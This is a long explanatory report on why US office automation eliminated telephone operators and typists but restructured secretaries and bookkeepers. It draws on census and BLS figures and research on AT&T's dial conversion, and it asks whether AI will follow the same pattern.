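# Why office automation eliminated some occupations and restructured others, and whether the pattern holds for AI

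## What does it mean for an occupation to vanish?

Office automation is the use of machines to do clerical work, such as connecting telephone calls, taking dictation, typing letters and keeping accounts. In the United States it runs from the mechanical telephone exchanges of the 1910s and 1920s, through dictation machines and word processors, to the personal computer. Over that period telephone operators, typists and office stenographers (clerks who took down speech in shorthand) almost disappeared. The work of bookkeepers and secretaries changed considerably, but each occupation still has more than a million workers. Court reporters, who record speech much as stenographers did, also remain.

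People who forecast the effects of artificial intelligence (AI) on work draw opposite lessons from this history. In the Forked Lightning newsletter essay *The Past, Present, and Future of Office Work*, the Harvard economist David Deming predicts that AI will eventually make administrative assistants and financial clerks extinct, though perhaps only after half a century. James Bessen, an economist at Boston University, finds the past more reassuring. In Charter's *What history says about the risk of AI automating jobs away*, he says people imagine machines taking over entire jobs, which he considers very unrealistic. The disagreement is partly about the future and partly about what has to happen before an occupation counts as gone.

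### Tasks, bundles and titles

A bookkeeper in a small firm enters invoices in a ledger, adds up the columns, reconciles the ledger with the bank statement, and telephones a customer whose payment matches no bill. Each of these is a task, meaning one identifiable piece of work. Together they form her task bundle, the tasks that one worker in the occupation must be able to do. An occupation is a set of tasks that employers hire one kind of worker to do and that official statistics count under one title. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), the U.S. federal agency that counts jobs, currently uses the title "bookkeeping, accounting, and auditing clerks" for her occupation and describes these workers as computing, classifying and recording financial data.

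Adding a column of figures is a routine task because its rules are explicit enough to write into a machine or a program. Deciding what to do about an unexplained payment may call for judgment if the firm's written rules do not settle the case.

Employers seldom hire one person to add and another to telephone, though in principle they could. Bessen (2016), in *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations*, explains why, following an argument by the economist Sherwin Rosen about learning. A bookkeeper has to understand how the firm's accounts fit together before she can do any of her tasks well, and learning this takes as much effort whether she then uses it for one hour a day or eight. So it makes sense to give her all the related work.

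Machines usually take over single tasks, and the same task can belong to several occupations. In an earlier draft of the paper, Bessen gives the example of routine arithmetic, which both accountants and file clerks do. A firm gains more by automating the accountant's arithmetic because the accountant's time costs more, even though the file clerk may do more routine work overall. The effect of an adding machine on accountants, file clerks or bookkeepers also depends heavily on how much of each occupation's work it covers. Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) contrast the automatic telephone switch, which displaced operators and sharply cut demand for their labor, with a tool that handles expense reports for academic economists, who can spend the freed time on other parts of their jobs.

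In this report, an occupation has *vanished* if it lost more than four-fifths of its peak employment while the service it supplied continued. An occupation was *restructured* if it lost tasks to machines but survived with a different mix of tasks, whether it shrank or grew. The four-fifths threshold is a convention, and a three-quarters threshold would classify the office occupations the same way.

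The condition about the service is needed because occupations also end for reasons that have little to do with machines doing their work. Boardinghouse keepers disappeared because Americans stopped wanting boardinghouses. Telegraph operators lost their jobs because better means of communication replaced the telegraph. *Clerical Employment and Technological Change* (Hunt and Hunt, 1986), a study of American office work by two economists at the Upjohn Institute for Employment Research, reports 34,811 telegraph operators in 1950 and 7,604 in 1980. Nobody built a machine to do the operator's part while the public went on sending telegrams as before. Something close to that did happen to elevator operators, who are gone although people still ride elevators.

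Some occupations are hard to place in these categories. Hunt and Hunt trace the number of clerks who ran tabulating machines, which analyzed data on punched cards, from 9,725 in 1950 up to 26,937 in 1960 and down to 3,345 in 1980. If their service was running tabulators, it became obsolete, but if it was processing business data, it continued on electronic computers and the tabulator operators vanished in the full sense. Self-service, in which customers use a machine to do the work themselves without a specialist, is also hard to classify. Bessen does not count it as automation, because the work moves from employee to customer and need not shrink, as with airline ticket kiosks. Yet elevator passengers now press the button themselves, and telephone callers dial. An occupation that ended partly because customers took over its work is just as gone for the people who held it, so the definition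 of a vanished occupation does not specify a cause.

### One title out of 271

In a widely cited count, Bessen checked which of the 271 detailed occupations in the 1950 US census still existed in 2010. He could attribute only one disappearance, that of elevator operators, largely to automation.

Bessen used IPUMS, a research project that makes old census records comparable, to follow the 1950 occupation titles through sixty years. IPUMS had already matched them to the 1990 and 2010 classifications. Census officials fold an occupation into a larger one when it becomes too small to count separately, so Bessen examined every 1950 title that had been renamed or merged into a broader category, and assigned a cause to each occupation that had ended. Fox News' *Machines have only completely stolen one US occupation since 1950* reports that 32 occupations ended through loss of demand, five through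 technological obsolescence and one through automation, leaving about 230 remaining.

An occupation can survive in this sense with very few workers. "Telephone operator" was a title in 1950 and the BLS still publishes a figure for it, so it survives, with 3,500 jobs in the whole country in 2025. The automatic switch, which Liu and colleagues use as their model of a technology that displaces an occupation, therefore adds nothing to Bessen's total. Typists and stenographers could not have added to it either, because the 1950 census had a single title for "stenographers, typists, and secretaries" (IPUMS USA, *Codes and Frequencies*). Even if typing jobs fell almost to nothing and stenography left the office altogether, the title would survive as long as there were secretaries.

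Bessen tested for complete automation because he was answering a 2013 forecast by two Oxford researchers, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, that nearly half of all American jobs were susceptible to it. If a machine does all of an occupation's work, jobs must disappear, but if it does only part, employment can rise or fall depending on demand. The distinction between mostly and completely automated is therefore the right one for his argument. His count is good evidence that complete automation is rare, but poor evidence about whether the people in an occupation will keep their jobs. Bessen himself notes that the number of telephone operators fell while the number of receptionists rose. A forecast of how many typists an employer will need has to be based on the number of typists employed, not on whether the occupation still exists.

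### Five office occupations, 1950 to 2025

The table covers five office occupations at three dates. The 1950 and 1980 figures come from Hunt and Hunt, who took them from the census. The latest figures come from three BLS publications: *Fastest declining occupations* for operators and typists, *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks*, and *Secretaries and Administrative Assistants*.

| Occupation | 1950 | 1980 | Latest | Change since 1980 |
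|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone and switchboard operators | 363,000 | 292,000 | 38,900 (2025) | −87% |
| Typists | 61,000 (doubtful estimate) | 701,000 | 40,400 (2025, including word processors) | −94% |
| Stenographers | 429,000 (estimate) | 86,000 | no separate figure | n/a |
| Secretaries | 1,006,000 (estimate) | 3,871,000 | 3,453,000 (2024) | −11% |
| Bookkeepers | 744,000 | 1,828,000 | 1,532,000 (2025) | −16% |

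The declines are larger when measured from the peak. According to Hunt and Hunt's adjusted census counts, employment peaked in 1970 at about 434,000 for telephone operators and 1.04 million for typists. It has since fallen by roughly 91% for operators and 96% for typists. Both occupations vanished, though Americans kept making telephone calls and producing typed documents. The number of stenographers fell by about four-fifths between 1950 and 1980, and the BLS table of declining occupations does not list them. There were far more secretaries and bookkeepers at the latest date than in 1950.

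Nobody collected these numbers as one series, and some are much less reliable than others. The least reliable is the 1950 figure for typists. That year's census counted typists only under a combined title, so Hunt and Hunt split it using later studies in which the Census Bureau coded the same households under two classifications. They converted the 1950 figures into 1960 categories, then into 1970 categories. For telephone operators and bookkeepers, this method gives numbers close to the Census Bureau's own historical series, which shows between 367,000 and 375,000 operators and about 739,000 bookkeepers, including the unemployed. For typists, it implies a ninefold increase in ten years, from 61,000 to 548,000.

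Hunt and Hunt accept that growth as real, but many of the typists of 1950 were probably misclassified as secretaries or stenographers. The total for the three occupations, about 1.5 million, is therefore more reliable than the count for any one of them. If some of those 429,000 stenographers were really typists, stenography declined less steeply than the table suggests. Changes in job titles also exaggerate the decline. Hunt and Hunt observe that dictation was probably increasing while stenographers disappeared, and that the people who typed it up from recordings were called secretaries or transcription machine operators.

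Another difficulty is that there are three defensible counts for 1980. The table uses the 1980 census under its own new classification. Hunt and Hunt also converted that census to the 1970 categories, and they report figures from the Current Population Survey, the government's monthly survey of households. The three counts for bookkeepers are 1.83 million, 1.80 million and 1.94 million, respectively. Those for typists vary much more, at 701,000, 800,000 and 1.04 million, partly because statisticians first counted word processor operators as typists, then grouped them with keypunch operators, who entered data on punched cards. The modern BLS title combines word processor operators and typists again. This should raise the 2025 figure, so the reclassification cannot explain why it is so low.

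The choice of source affects the conclusion most for secretaries. The census and the Current Population Survey ask households what people do, while the BLS figures for recent years rest largely on reports from employers. Jamaica Gleaner (2026) reports, from the household survey, that the number of secretaries and administrative assistants fell from about 3.5 million in 2004 to 2.1 million in 2024, whereas the BLS jobs count for 2024 is 3.45 million.

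Some of the gap may come from how people describe their own jobs. Hunt and Hunt found that households report more accountants relative to bookkeepers than employers do, which they attribute to "title exaggeration". A secretary who tells a survey-taker that she is an office manager would have the same effect. Because the 1980 census also collected its data from households, the fairer comparison is probably between household surveys, which show about 3.9 million secretaries in 1980 and 2.1 million in 2024. On that comparison, the occupation lost nearly half its workers, and the 11% in the table greatly understates the decline. The loss is still well short of four-fifths, so secretaries remain a restructured occupation on either measure.

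### The rise and fall of office work

All five occupations belonged to a sector that expanded for eighty years and then contracted. In the Census Bureau series, the number of stenographers, typists and secretaries rose from 134,000 in 1900 to about 1.6 million in 1950. Deming's essay attributes this growth to the typewriter, which made accurate written records cheap. Businesses wanted many more of them, and each machine needed a typist. He estimates that office and administrative support as a whole peaked in 1980 at 12.7% of American workers. By 2022 the share had fallen to 6.8%.

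Other writers give a higher peak because they define clerical work more broadly. Hunt and Hunt report that clerical workers rose from just under one in ten of the employed in 1940 to one in five in 1980, but they include cashiers, postal clerks, teachers' aides and insurance adjusters. They also found that the clerical share stopped rising after 1980 and that the number of clerical workers fell between 1981 and 1982, the first drop in a quarter-century apart from one year when the definitions changed. A deep recession at the same time made the cause hard to identify.

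Deming attributes the long decline to the personal computer. A typist no longer had to retype a page to correct it, a clerk could find a document by searching for a word, and copying a file cost almost nothing. In *Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market*, Deming, Ong and Summers (2024) find that front-office jobs such as secretary and back-office jobs such as billing have lost more than half their share of employment since 1990, while managers and business analysts have multiplied. Deming and his coauthors concede that part of this shift may be title inflation, which also complicates the count of secretaries.

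Because the workforce grew, an occupation's share of employment can fall much faster than its number of jobs. Total employment was about 98 million in 1980, and the BLS counts 170 million jobs in 2025. Bookkeepers went from roughly 1.9% of the total to 0.9%, losing half their share but only a sixth of their number. Deming and colleagues prefer shares for long comparisons because the size and make-up of the labor force change so much. Telephone operators declined steeply by either measure, from about one worker in 330 in 1980 to about one in 4,400 now.

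## Why did telephone operators vanish, and why did it take sixty years?

Telephone operators connected American calls by hand from 1878, when the first exchange opened, until 1978, when the Bell System converted its last manual exchange. The Bell System was the group of regional companies through which AT&T ran most of the country's telephones. By 1920 AT&T was the largest employer in the United States, and operators made up about half its staff. A machine that could do the main part of their work had existed since 1889, but AT&T first put one into service in 1919 and then took almost sixty years to install them everywhere. For most of that time the number of operators rose.

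### How an operator connected a call

All the telephone lines in a neighborhood or small town ended in rows of jacks on a switchboard at one exchange, which typically served up to 10,000 subscribers. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) describes how operators connected the calls. When a caller lifted the receiver, a lamp lit up in front of an "A" operator, who plugged a cord into the caller's line and asked for the number. In a small town she could plug the other end into the line the caller wanted and ring it. In a city she usually had to pass the call to a "B" operator, who rang the telephone and completed the connection. Some calls between exchanges also went through a third operator at a "tandem" board. The A operator also monitored the call, tracked its length and wrote the billing ticket. At peak times an A operator might connect 200 to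 300 calls an hour and a B operator 800 to 1,000, or about one every four seconds.

Dial telephones split the work of connecting a call between the caller and a machine. Each turn of the dial sent electrical pulses to the exchange, where they moved a series of selectors until a circuit joined the two telephones. The change was therefore partly self-service, although the caller spent only a few seconds dialing.

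Operators still had to handle long-distance calls, number requests, emergencies, and callers who had dialed nonworking numbers. But in large exchanges, separate operators already did most of that work. A and B operators spent their days connecting local calls, and once machines did that, they had very little other work for the company to build a new job around.

### Why manual switching became expensive

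In an exchange with N subscribers, each can call N − 1 others, so there are N(N − 1)/2 possible connections, counting each pair once. That is 499,500 for 1,000 subscribers and 49,995,000 for 10,000, so a tenfold increase in subscribers multiplies the possible connections by about a hundred. A city with 45,000 subscribers has more than a billion possible connections.

Most pairs of subscribers never called each other, but as the number of possible pairs grew, each call became harder to connect. Operators had to reach more positions on the switchboard and learn more exchange names, and more calls passed through two or three operators. Feigenbaum and Gross treat the cost of manual service as rising roughly with the square of the number of subscribers, which is probably too steep. By their own summary of industry censuses, the number of telephones grew about tenfold between 1902 and 1937, while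 calls grew sixfold and employment fivefold. Dial equipment held down employment toward the end of that period, but there is little sign in these figures that staff grew with the square of the network. The weaker claim, that each additional subscriber cost more to serve than the last, is enough to explain why AT&T worried about its largest cities.

AT&T also worried about finding enough operators. It wanted young women, preferably high school graduates living with their families, with good eyesight, a pleasant voice and an even temper, and it did not hire Black operators until after 1940. As many as 40% of operators left in a year. One observer warned in 1930 that if AT&T kept growing at that rate, it would soon need most of the young women in American cities. Feigenbaum and Gross point out that the company caused some of this shortage itself. They also find that the share of young women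 who were employed did not predict which cities AT&T converted first, so a general shortage of workers probably did not drive the conversions.

### Why AT&T waited until 1919

Almon Strowger, an undertaker in Kansas City, invented the automatic switch in 1889. According to a well-known story, the local operator was married to a competitor and sent Strowger's calls to her husband. Independent telephone companies adopted his system on a small scale, especially in rural exchanges that struggled to provide service around the clock. AT&T ran its own early trials, but according to an internal history from 1937, which Feigenbaum and Gross quote, the equipment offered no material savings over manual operation and no better service. AT&T's engineers did not recommend mechanical switching for large cities until 1917, when they expected it to reduce the number of operators by 70 to 80%.

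Feigenbaum and Gross argue that automation was slow partly because the machine was poor and partly because of interdependence, the degree to which changing one task forces changes in others. AT&T had designed its whole business around operators answering when customers picked up the telephone. Its telephones had no dials. Callers asked for an exchange by name and then gave four digits, which a numbers-only dial could not handle. Operators also supplied billing information and helped callers who were lost. State regulators approved rates based on the company's costs, and operators were the main cost that varied with the amount of service.

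AT&T had to change all of this more or less together. It solved the numbering problem by printing letters beside the digits on the dial, so callers could spell the start of the exchange name. It gave subscribers new telephones and directories, and taught them to dial through newspapers, radio, movie previews and live demonstrations. It rewired exchanges and sometimes put up new buildings. In the months before a conversion, it needed operators for jobs that were about to end. Some customers resented having to do the operator's work.

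In a simple mathematical model of the argument, a firm carries out *n* activities, such as billing or customer service. Each activity has its own task and also depends on one task shared by all of them, which Feigenbaum and Gross call the integral task. For AT&T, the integral task is connecting calls. Automating either of an activity's two tasks lowers the activity's cost by α/2. The cost is a further β lower when both tasks are done by hand or both by machine, because the two fit together. Automating any one task requires an investment of θ. The example in the table uses invented values of α = 0.2 and β = 0.15.

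| What the firm automates | Cost per activity | Example | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 − β | 0.85 | none |
| Only the integral task | 1 − α/2 | 0.90 | θ |
| Everything | 1 − α − β | 0.65 | (n + 1)θ |

In the example, the machine is cheaper than the operator, but a firm that buys only the machine raises its costs because its other activities don't fit the machine. This happens whenever β is greater than α/2, however little the machine costs to install. Automating everything would save a lot, but the firm would have to pay for *n* + 1 changes at once, so it may be sensible to keep its operators until the machine improves or its market grows.

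Nobody has measured α or β for AT&T, so the model shows that the explanation is coherent but not that it is right. Better evidence comes from cities that switched to dial, where Feigenbaum and Gross find that the number of operators fell by nearly half and total telephone employment by about 30%. The companies also took on more clerks and mechanics and replaced electricians with electrical engineers, so other parts of the business clearly changed along with the switchboard.

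It is harder to say how many of the thirty years before 1919 interdependence explains. AT&T's engineers inspected working Strowger exchanges in Chicago, Dayton and several other cities in 1904, so the machine was usable fifteen years before AT&T used it. That favors an explanation specific to AT&T. But the company may simply have expected better performance than its small rivals did, and its tests before the 1910s gave it no reason to switch.

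The interdependence in this case was between the switchboard and the rest of the company, not among the tasks within an operator's job. Feigenbaum and Gross rejected the idea that AT&T was slow because operators also monitored calls and wrote tickets, since the company handed those tasks to other workers without much trouble. So interdependence delayed the loss of the operators' jobs, but gave AT&T no reason to keep those jobs once the new system worked.

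### Why the last exchange waited until 1978

After 1919 AT&T knew how to convert an exchange, and newspapers described conversions that followed much the same steps in city after city. About 32% of Bell telephones had dial service by 1930 and 60% by 1940. In 1940 Congress heard that machines would take over telephone service completely "in a few years", but it took thirty-eight years. The Depression slowed investment, and wartime limits on copper stopped nearly all conversions, but these interruptions were too short to explain the delay.

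City size explains much more of the timing. By 1940 AT&T and the other companies had at least partly converted 98% of the fifty largest cities in Feigenbaum and Gross's sample to automatic switching, 79% of the next fifty, 31% of those ranked 101 to 500, and 7% of the rest. An automatic exchange needed a large investment however few people used it, and it saved the most where manual switching was most complicated. Automating an exchange with a tenth of the customers saves a hundredth as much if the cost of manual switching rises with the square of the number of subscribers, and a tenth as much if it rises in proportion. In a small town one operator could often handle the whole call, so there was less inefficiency to remove.

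Small exchanges became worth converting as equipment improved and towns grew. There were many, since more than two-fifths of Americans lived in rural areas in 1940. The last one the Bell System converted was on Santa Catalina Island, an island of about 2,000 residents off the California coast.

American regulation is an unlikely cause of AT&T's slow automation. AT&T was a monopoly with little competition, but its regulators let it earn a return on what it invested, so buying switches helped it justify higher rates. Britain and Australia, where the state ran the telephones, were just as slow. Britain opened its first automatic exchange in 1912 and closed its last manual one in 1976. In Australia the dates were 1912 and 1991. The comparison cannot separate the effect of interdependence from that of small exchanges, which all three countries had to deal with.

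### What happened to the women at the switchboards

*Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) uses the uneven spread of dial service to measure its effect on workers. Lawrence, Massachusetts, got dial service in December 1924, while Lowell, a similar mill town ten miles away, kept its operators until March 1939. Engineers could move a small city's lines from the manual switchboard to automatic equipment in a few minutes, in what was called a cutover. Feigenbaum and Gross dated the cutovers by combining a 1937 AT&T list with reports from more than 26,000 newspaper pages. They then compared census records from 1910 to 1940 for about 2,850 cities of up to 100,000 people, 261 of which had a cutover before the 1940 census.

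After a city's cutover, the number of white, American-born women aged 16 to 25 working as operators immediately fell by 50 to 80%. This group held most operator jobs, and the drop eliminated about 2% of all its jobs in the city. Because turnover among operators was high, the loss affected many more people than that figure suggests. Feigenbaum and Gross estimate that nearly 14% of white, American-born women born around 1900 worked as operators at some point.

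To find out what became of the operators themselves, Feigenbaum and Gross followed individual women from one census to the next. This is difficult because most women changed their surnames when they married, so the researchers used FamilySearch, a genealogy website where people attach census records to their ancestors' pages. They linked 16,253 operators from 1920 to 1930 and 11,220 from 1930 to 1940. They matched most of these women with working neighbors of similar age, race and family situation, and compared the two groups in cities with and without a cutover.

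The table shows the effect, in percentage points, of a cutover on women who were operators at the start of the decade, using the paper's strictest comparison.

| Ten years later | All ages | Aged 26 or over at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Still a telephone company operator | −8.1 | −12.0 |
| In another telephone company job | +1.0 | +2.3 |
| Operator for another employer | +0.3 (not significant) | +0.5 (not significant) |
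| Working at all | −3.6 | −7.5 |
| In a lower-paying occupation, if working | +10.1 | +6.1 (not significant) |

Most operators left within ten years whether or not their city switched to dial service. In cities that kept manual service, operators were only about 24 percentage points more likely than their neighbors to be telephone company operators a decade later, and switching to dial removed a third of that difference. Women over 25, for whom operating was more often a career, lost the most. More than half of the older women displaced by the dial were no longer working ten years later. Those who still worked were in occupations that typically paid about 5% less than the ones they would otherwise have held.

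The pay figure probably understates the loss. The census did not record wages until 1940, so Feigenbaum and Gross assigned each woman the median earnings of women in her occupation. A move to a worse-paid job in the same occupation would therefore not show up as a loss. A census taken every ten years also misses months of unemployment. They cite a small survey by the federal Women's Bureau, which asked 78 displaced operators in two cities what they were doing a year later. Eighteen were working for the telephone company again. Another 33 had found jobs elsewhere, including ten in shops, eight in offices and seven at private switchboards. Many of the women had spent time out of work and then earned less.

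The linked records cover only about one in six operators, and they are not a random sample because they favor women whose descendants take an interest in family history. Feigenbaum and Gross gave more weight to the kinds of women the method tends to miss. They also found that women in cities with a cutover were as likely to appear in the linked records as women in other cities. This check matters more because the estimates compare the two groups of cities.

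### The women who came later

Among young women who reached working age after a cutover, the share working as operators fell by 0.66 percentage points, but the share with any job barely changed (0.03 points). School attendance and marriage did not change detectably either.

This result is imprecise. The standard error on the employment figure is 0.43 points, so the usual 95% range just includes a loss as large as the whole fall in operator jobs. The growth of particular occupations is better evidence that other work replaced operating. Among young women with jobs, the share in restaurant work rose by 0.8 points and the share working as typists, stenographers and secretaries by 0.5. Some increase was inevitable because the shares must add up to 100%, but if the women who would have been operators had spread across occupations in the usual proportions, restaurants would have gained less than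 0.1 points and secretarial work about 0.2. The new jobs were on average slightly worse, and the youngest women, who more often went into restaurants, lost the most.

Feigenbaum and Gross tested several explanations for why so many found work:

- Young women's wages might have fallen until employers were willing to hire them. They found no such fall, but the wage data come from a single year and could hide a change of up to 10% in either direction.
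- Would-be operators might have pushed other workers out of offices and restaurants. Young white women's share of those occupations did not rise.
- The dial might have created other jobs for women in the telephone business. It created jobs for technicians, but nearly all of them were men.
- Cheaper telephone service might have helped the whole local economy. In fact telephone companies usually raised their rates after a cutover, and dialing saved a business less than an hour and a half per telephone each year.
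- Electricity or motor vehicles might have reached the same cities at the same time. The numbers of electricians, mechanics and truck drivers did not jump after cutovers.

The remaining explanation is that employers found new uses for women who would otherwise have worked at the switchboard. The direct evidence comes from office work. Most of the growth in typing and secretarial jobs was in local industries that had not employed such workers before, as when a doctor hired a stenographer to take notes on patients. The same pattern was not found in restaurants.

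Cutovers did hurt young women where demand for labor was weak. Employment fell afterward in the cities that the early Depression hit hardest, and adjustment was also harder in manufacturing towns, which offered women fewer office jobs. The smooth adjustment depended partly on when and where a cutover happened. It was also helped by the growth of clerical work during these decades, and later displaced workers cannot count on similar growth.

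### Which operators remained

The operators who stayed handled the calls that the dial could not, such as long-distance, information and emergency calls. These were harder than local calls, and the companies wanted experienced staff for them. The share of telephone company operators who were white, American-born women aged 16 to 25 fell from about 72% in 1910 to 28% in 1940, while the share who were married rose from 8% to 40%. The companies had also almost stopped hiring beginners in cities that had switched to dial, which would have made the workforce older even if the remaining work had been no harder.

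A second group of operators worked outside the telephone companies, at the switchboards of large firms, hotels and hospitals, where they answered incoming calls and put them through to the right extension. The dial did not replace these operators, because a caller who dialed a hotel's number still reached the hotel's operator, who had to find out which guest or department the caller wanted. The table combines census counts from Feigenbaum and Gross up to 1940 with counts that Hunt and Hunt adjusted to the Census Bureau's 1970 definitions.

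| Year | Telephone companies | Other employers | All operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1910 | 73,000 | 2,400 | 75,400 |
| 1920 | 134,600 | 5,700 | 140,400 |
| 1930 | 182,000 | 22,800 | 204,900 |
| 1940 | 152,700 | 41,200 | 193,900 |
| 1950 | n/a | n/a | 363,500 |
| 1960 | n/a | n/a | 374,500 |
| 1970 | n/a | n/a | 433,700 |
| 1980 | n/a | n/a | 314,700 |

During the 1930s the telephone companies lost about 29,000 operators while other employers gained about 18,000, so the national total fell by only 5%, even though the share of Bell telephones with a dial almost doubled. The other employers needed operators for their private switchboards, which were growing because more organizations were using telephones. Feigenbaum and Gross find no sign that cutovers to dial created any of these jobs, and few of the displaced women moved into them.

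The two sets of figures do not form one series, so the size of the jump between 1940 and 1950 is uncertain. But there were certainly far more operators after the war than before it, and their number kept rising until 1970, for three reasons. Dial service reached small exchanges late and hardly spread at all in the early 1940s. It replaced operators only in local switching, so as Americans used the telephone more, they also made more of the long-distance and information calls that still needed an operator. And offices kept adding their own switchboards, although their share of the later growth is unknown because the counts that separate them from telephone companies end in 1940.

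The total fell only when machines took over these other tasks too. Callers began to dial their own long-distance calls. Hunt and Hunt attribute the decline of the 1970s partly to computers in the telephone companies' information services and partly to modern switching equipment in business customers' offices. In the government's household survey, the number of operators fell 28%, from 394,000 in 1972 to 283,000 in 1982, long after nearly all local calls had become automatic.

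Operator jobs have lasted longer at private switchboards than at the telephone companies. In 1940, telephone companies employed almost four in five operators. By 2025, only 38,900 operators were left, and all but 3,500 of them worked at switchboards for hospitals, hotels, answering services and similar employers.

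## Why did typists vanish while secretaries kept a changed job?

Typists and secretaries used the same machines in the same offices, and both occupations grew for much of the twentieth century. Typists have since almost disappeared. Secretaries have also lost many jobs, but more than two million remain even by the lowest count. Most of the difference comes from their other duties. Typists in large offices did little but type, while secretaries spent part of the day on telephone calls, files, appointments and visitors, and somebody still had to handle those after the typing moved elsewhere.

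### How typing became a job

Before the typewriter, clerks wrote and copied business letters by hand at about 30 words a minute. The first commercially successful typewriter, the Remington No. 2, cost about $100 in the late nineteenth century, or roughly $4,000 in today's money. Deming's essay in Forked Lightning describes a contest that Remington publicized to show that a skilled operator could reach 100 words a minute by touch typing, using most of her fingers without looking at the keys. With carbon paper, she could also make several copies at once.

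Few managers had reason to become skilled typists. Their time cost more than a typist's, and a mistake or a change of mind often meant typing the whole page again, so it made sense to write or dictate a draft and have a typist produce the clean copy. Transcribing took training, even though the typist decided nothing about the letter's content. Census officials counted office workers as "clerks and copyists" before 1910, then as "stenographers and typists", and added the word "secretaries" only in 1940.

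Women took most of the new jobs. In the law offices of the 1870s, young men worked as clerks while they trained to be lawyers (Batlan 2010, *If you become his second wife, you are a fool*). By 1920 women made up 48% of American clerical workers, and leading law firms had begun to replace their male clerks with female secretaries. Davies argues in *Woman's Place Is at the Typewriter* that the work narrowed as women replaced men. Male clerks had learned a business by doing a bit of everything, whereas the women who followed them had little prospect of running one. It is uncertain how much the typewriter contributed to these changes. Hoke, of the Milwaukee Public Museum, questions the popular story that it got women out of the house. Typewriters and female secretaries spread equally fast, so the timing alone cannot show which helped the other.

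"Secretary" was an older and grander title than "typist". It originally meant a person entrusted with secrets. According to Robbins's *Secretary jobs in the age of AI*, many nineteenth-century secretaries were young men learning to manage by assisting a manager. Some of that role survived when women took the job. *Woman's Place Is at the Typewriter* cites a 1934 manual whose author insisted that a secretary differed fundamentally from a stenographer. The Katharine Gibbs schools, the most famous secretarial colleges, taught typing and shorthand but also filing, budgeting, taxes and how to greet a guest.

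### Typing pools and word-processing centers

Large companies put their typists in pools that served the whole building. In the 1920s William Henry Leffingwell, who wanted offices to run like factories, proposed that managers record dictation on wax cylinders and that messenger boys carry these to a central room, where typists would transcribe them all day for bonus pay. A pool kept each typist busy and made her output easy to measure, but it also reduced her job to a single task. If typing moved elsewhere, the pool would have no other work for her.

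Companies revived the idea fifty years later with better machines. In 1964 IBM introduced a typewriter that recorded keystrokes on magnetic tape. The operator corrected errors by backspacing and typing over them, then put in a clean sheet, and the machine retyped the corrected text at about 175 words a minute. In 1972 it cost $7,875, too much to give one to every secretary, so IBM promoted the "word processing center", a room where a few specialists would use the machines to type for everyone.

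Walter Kleinschrod, a trade-magazine editor who campaigned for these centers, cited findings that a secretary might spend only 19% of her time typing and proofreading and 2% taking dictation. He thought it wasteful to leave typing to people who did so little of it, and he suggested that a well-supervised center might speed it up by 500 to 1,000%. Because he was arguing for the centers, his figures for secretaries' time may be too low. But if they are roughly right, a company could take away all of a secretary's typing and still leave her with most of her job.

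Two cases reported in *EDP Analyzer* (1977), a publication on business computing, show how this worked. Coast Federal Savings, a Los Angeles savings and loan company with about 700 employees, studied its paperwork with IBM in 1974. The study team recommended a center with five automatic typewriters and a central dictation system, run by three "correspondence secretaries" and a supervisor, and expected it to break even within a year. In a security division, fifteen senior staff had shared one typist and one secretary, and had done some of their own typing and filing because there was too much work for two people. When a center took over the typing in June 1976, both positions became administrative secretarial positions, and an analyst set about dividing the remaining work between them.

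Work in the centers was often unpleasant. An operator from Evanston, Illinois, wrote to a trade magazine in the early 1970s that she had the lowest salary in the office, faced a wall all day, and had seen two-thirds of the word-processing staff leave within a year. She predicted that easier correction would lead to endless rewriting. The centers handled complicated documents badly, and by 1975 IBM conceded that it had pushed such centers on firms they did not suit.

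Law firms were among the most eager buyers of word-processing equipment. Karen Nussbaum, who directed Nine to Five, an association of working women, said in The Christian Science Monitor's *New Tools for Old Tasks* (January 1989) that the typical law office in the 1970s tried to move secretaries away from their lawyers and into word-processing clusters. Some firms later returned secretaries to their lawyers but kept typing pools that ran all night. Nussbaum thought the technology had split the secretary's job in two, leaving a few people with the administrative work and many more with the drudgery. That was a reasonable reading of the 1980s, but the drudgery later proved less secure than the administrative work.

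### How the typing passed to the authors

It took cheaper machines, as well as easier correction, to move typing from typists to the people who wrote the documents. From 1973 an operator could see a full page on a screen and change it before printing, but the first machine that could do this cost $18,000. To justify that price, a company needed a typist to use it all day. Personal computers did the job badly at first, but by the mid-1980s they could match the specialized machines for less money, and a company could afford to leave one idle on a lawyer's desk for most of the day.

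Once authors could edit on a screen, they had much less reason to employ a typist. With a typewriter, an author who wanted to change a paragraph marked up the draft, waited for the typist to retype the page, and then checked it for new mistakes. With a screen, the author could make the change in about the time it took to mark it, so even an author who typed slowly could save time.

Managers took up typing for themselves unevenly. In *The case of the disappearing secretary*, the British writer Manthorpe reports that his mother returned to secretarial work after maternity leave in 1982 to find the bosses doing their own typing, "seemingly overnight". But at the end of the decade Pat Kennedy, an assistant at a Boston real-estate firm, told The Christian Science Monitor that all the secretaries there still took dictation by hand. By then, 60 to 70% of offices had personal computers. Sales of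 electronic typewriters kept growing until at least 1988.

Most typing jobs had gone by 2000. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed full time* series, from the household survey, shows 282,000 full-time word processors and typists that year, 114,000 in 2010 and 23,000 in 2021. The figure rose to 48,000 in 2025, but the survey reaches very few people in so small an occupation, so the rise may be only sampling error.

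Office workers now type their own reports and answer their own mail, and email replaced the printed letters that typists used to produce. This shifted much more work to users than the telephone dial did, because typing takes up part of every working day. Employers pay for that time through the salaries of lawyers, engineers and managers.

### What secretaries did besides typing

A mid-century manager who wanted to send a memo dictated it. As Manthorpe describes it, the secretary took it down, typed it, made, collated and distributed the copies, and filed one. She also kept the appointment diary, which might exist only on her desk, and decided which callers to put through. Some of this was routine, but screening calls or rearranging a crowded day took judgment and some knowledge of the boss. Robbins, who worked as a secretary at *The New Yorker* in the 1980s, adds that a good secretary knew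 how to put people off tactfully and when to advise caution.

The mix of secretaries' tasks had begun to change before the personal computer. In Time's *Rebel Secretaries*, Edith Foster, director of instruction at the Gibbs schools, says that automation had reduced the time needed for typing and filing, and that more bosses wanted assistants who worked with them rather than for them. The article is more cautious about how far this shift had gone. In 1989 Jerry Heitman, the head of a secretaries' association, told The Christian Science Monitor that secretaries had to know spreadsheets and organize reports for the boss to present. He said the extra responsibility brought more pay, but not always.

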